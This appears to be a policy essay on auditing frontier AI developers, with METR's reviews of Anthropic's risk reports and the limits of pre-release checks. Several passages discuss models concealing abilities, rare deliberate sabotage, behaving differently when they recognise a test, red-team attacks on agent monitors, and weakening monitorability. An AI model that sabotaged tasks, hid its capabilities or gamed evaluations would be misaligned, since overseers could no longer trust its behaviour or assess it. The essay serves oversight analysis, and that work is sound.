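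The audits would cover the whole company as well as its released products, including internal use, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. They would address four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose the metrics, whereas under the AI Act providers of high-risk systems mostly choose their own.

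Since audits can differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 needs more access to non-public information, relies less on what the company states, and considers the risks of the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
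- AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

So a developer determined to deceive its auditors could pass an audit even at the level recommended for the leading companies. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can still catch mistakes and exaggeration, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud.

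An audit would come with conditions and lapse automatically if they no longer held. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model was safe for internal use as long as it had no internet access. That conclusion would lapse if the company connected the model to the internet. A notified body's certificate can last four years, but Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a frontier developer can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

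They also want to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and call for research into payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They propose a separate oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so some would gain from the plan.

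Under the proposal, insurers, investors and government buyers could demand an audit even without a law that makes release conditional on one. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, explain why a company might agree. They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E − λσ, where σ is the spread of possible returns and λ is how much the investor dislikes risk. In an invented example, a product with an expected return of €100 million, a spread of €60 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth €70 million to the investor. If an audit reduces the spread to €40 million, the product's value rises to €80 million, so the audit is worthwhile at any price below €10 million.

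This gives a developer a reason to control the risks that it or its customers would pay for, but not the risk of harm to strangers who never sue, because such harm appears in neither E nor σ. Moreira Tomei and colleagues accept that markets alone cannot adequately protect society.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside assessors can establish at present. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), part of which concerns misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic used a chain of claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, including that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that unnoticed severe misalignment was very unlikely.

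In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes and clarifications.

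Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

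A notified body that reached the same view would face a difficult choice, because it would have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, and METR came closer to saying that they may not need to be yet. A certificate issued on that ground should expire as soon as the company has a more capable model, which could happen within months.

The review also came too late to act as a check before release, since it appeared in October and concerned the risk in July. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, whose faults included counting a missing survey answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release, which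 is evidence that an assessor working before release could not have used.

#### More access and more redactions

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Anthropic had also signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

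The first results were METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a companion review. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

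METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

The access gave METR details that the public did not have. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

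Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, models' benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions that mostly fitted the data about equally well, the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9. If a release had depended on the rate staying below twice its earlier level, these measurements could not have shown whether it met that condition. A company that preferred a low number could have found a respectable method that produced one.

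METR had some advantages over a notified body, including long conversations with the people who built the models. But a notified body would have a stronger legal position, because it could demand the data it needed and refuse a certificate, while METR depends on the company's willingness to give it access.

### What assessors can verify

Some of the relevant safeguards are fairly easy to test. An assessor can hire people to try to steal a model or to get instructions for a weapon out of it. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. So outsiders can find faults that the companies missed, though finding none in three weeks would not prove that none exist.

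Establishing what a model cannot do is harder. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR also used background information and some evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

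The hardest question is whether a model will behave well when it matters. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. If an assessor gives it 1,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that it sabotages none of them. The assessor would need about 30,000 tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would sabotage about 100 of them.

More tests reduce this problem only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The UK institute AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models often recognise when they are being tested, so a pass may show only how a model behaves when it suspects a test. Anthropic also lists this as a limitation of its own assessment.

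Assessors can partly get around the problem by studying records of real use. Companies often have a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An assessor who approved a monitoring system for one model would therefore have to test it again for the next.

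### What a mandatory check would add

Unlike voluntary restraint, a mandatory check would also apply to a company's rivals. Suppose two developers each value three more months of safety work at €500 million because of the accidents it would avoid. If one waits alone, it loses €1 billion in sales to the other, so it releases its model now. If a law makes both wait, each loses perhaps €200 million, and both are better off. This may be why a company can sincerely call for regulation while dropping its own promise to pause.

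A check before market entry also makes most sense where later remedies fail. A developer cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the parameters for anyone to download, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay. Laufer and colleagues showed that a developer may even do less about safety if regulators put duties only on the businesses that build on its model.

Only a handful of developers can afford to train a leading model, so an authority could identify them more easily than the makers of hiring tools, many of which it may not know about. The largest training runs also need enormous data centres, which could help the authority find them in time for a check before training. That check could cover security, internal use and the conditions for stopping, but not the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. A check before release could examine the model,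 but it would come after most of the money had been spent, when the pressure to approve would be greatest.

### Objections and replies

There are no mature standards for an assessor to apply. AISI is working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. A law passed too early could make companies put effort into tests known to be poor. Supporters can reply that waiting for standards could delay a law indefinitely, and that legislators could begin with things assessors already know how to examine, such as protection against theft and access to incident records. The reply is reasonable, but such checks would provide little evidence of whether the model itself is safe.

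Expertise is scarce too. METR's recent assessment of research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. If ten developers each released three models a year, and every model needed a team of eight for that long, the work would occupy around 60 people full-time. That is a small number for a government, but AI companies want to hire the same people, and the assessors would need to cover biology, computer security and the inner workings of models. If they started only when a model was finished, they would also delay every release by about 11 weeks. Embedding them in the company would avoid most of the delay, but they might come to share the company's views.

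Large companies can bear the cost of an assessment more easily than small ones. A €5 million assessment takes 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns €500 million and 25% at one that earns €20 million. Supporters would exempt small developers, as New York does. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so a small company may eventually be able to build a dangerous model and remain exempt. Legislators can base the exemption on a model's abilities instead, but someone would then have to test the model to determine whether it is exempt.

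The objection that companies could move abroad is weak against a check before release, because a company that moves must still comply if it sells in the EU. It is much stronger against a check on training or internal use, because a company can do both in a country without such rules. The EU could require evidence about training and internal use as a condition of later sale, and a company that wanted to sell there would have to keep records from the start. The condition would not affect a company that never meant to sell in the EU, or one that gave its model away online from outside it.

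The remaining objection is that an official pass could make customers less careful. A bank might rely on the certificate instead of running its own tests. This danger is serious when a model may have recognised the tests, and when the public has to rely on an assessor's judgment because the evidence is secret. Supporters answer that developers' unaudited claims are also misleading, and that a good report states its own limits. In its evaluation of Mythos 5, for example, METR reported that the tasks had been too easy to show how capable the model was, which readers could not have learned from a certificate.
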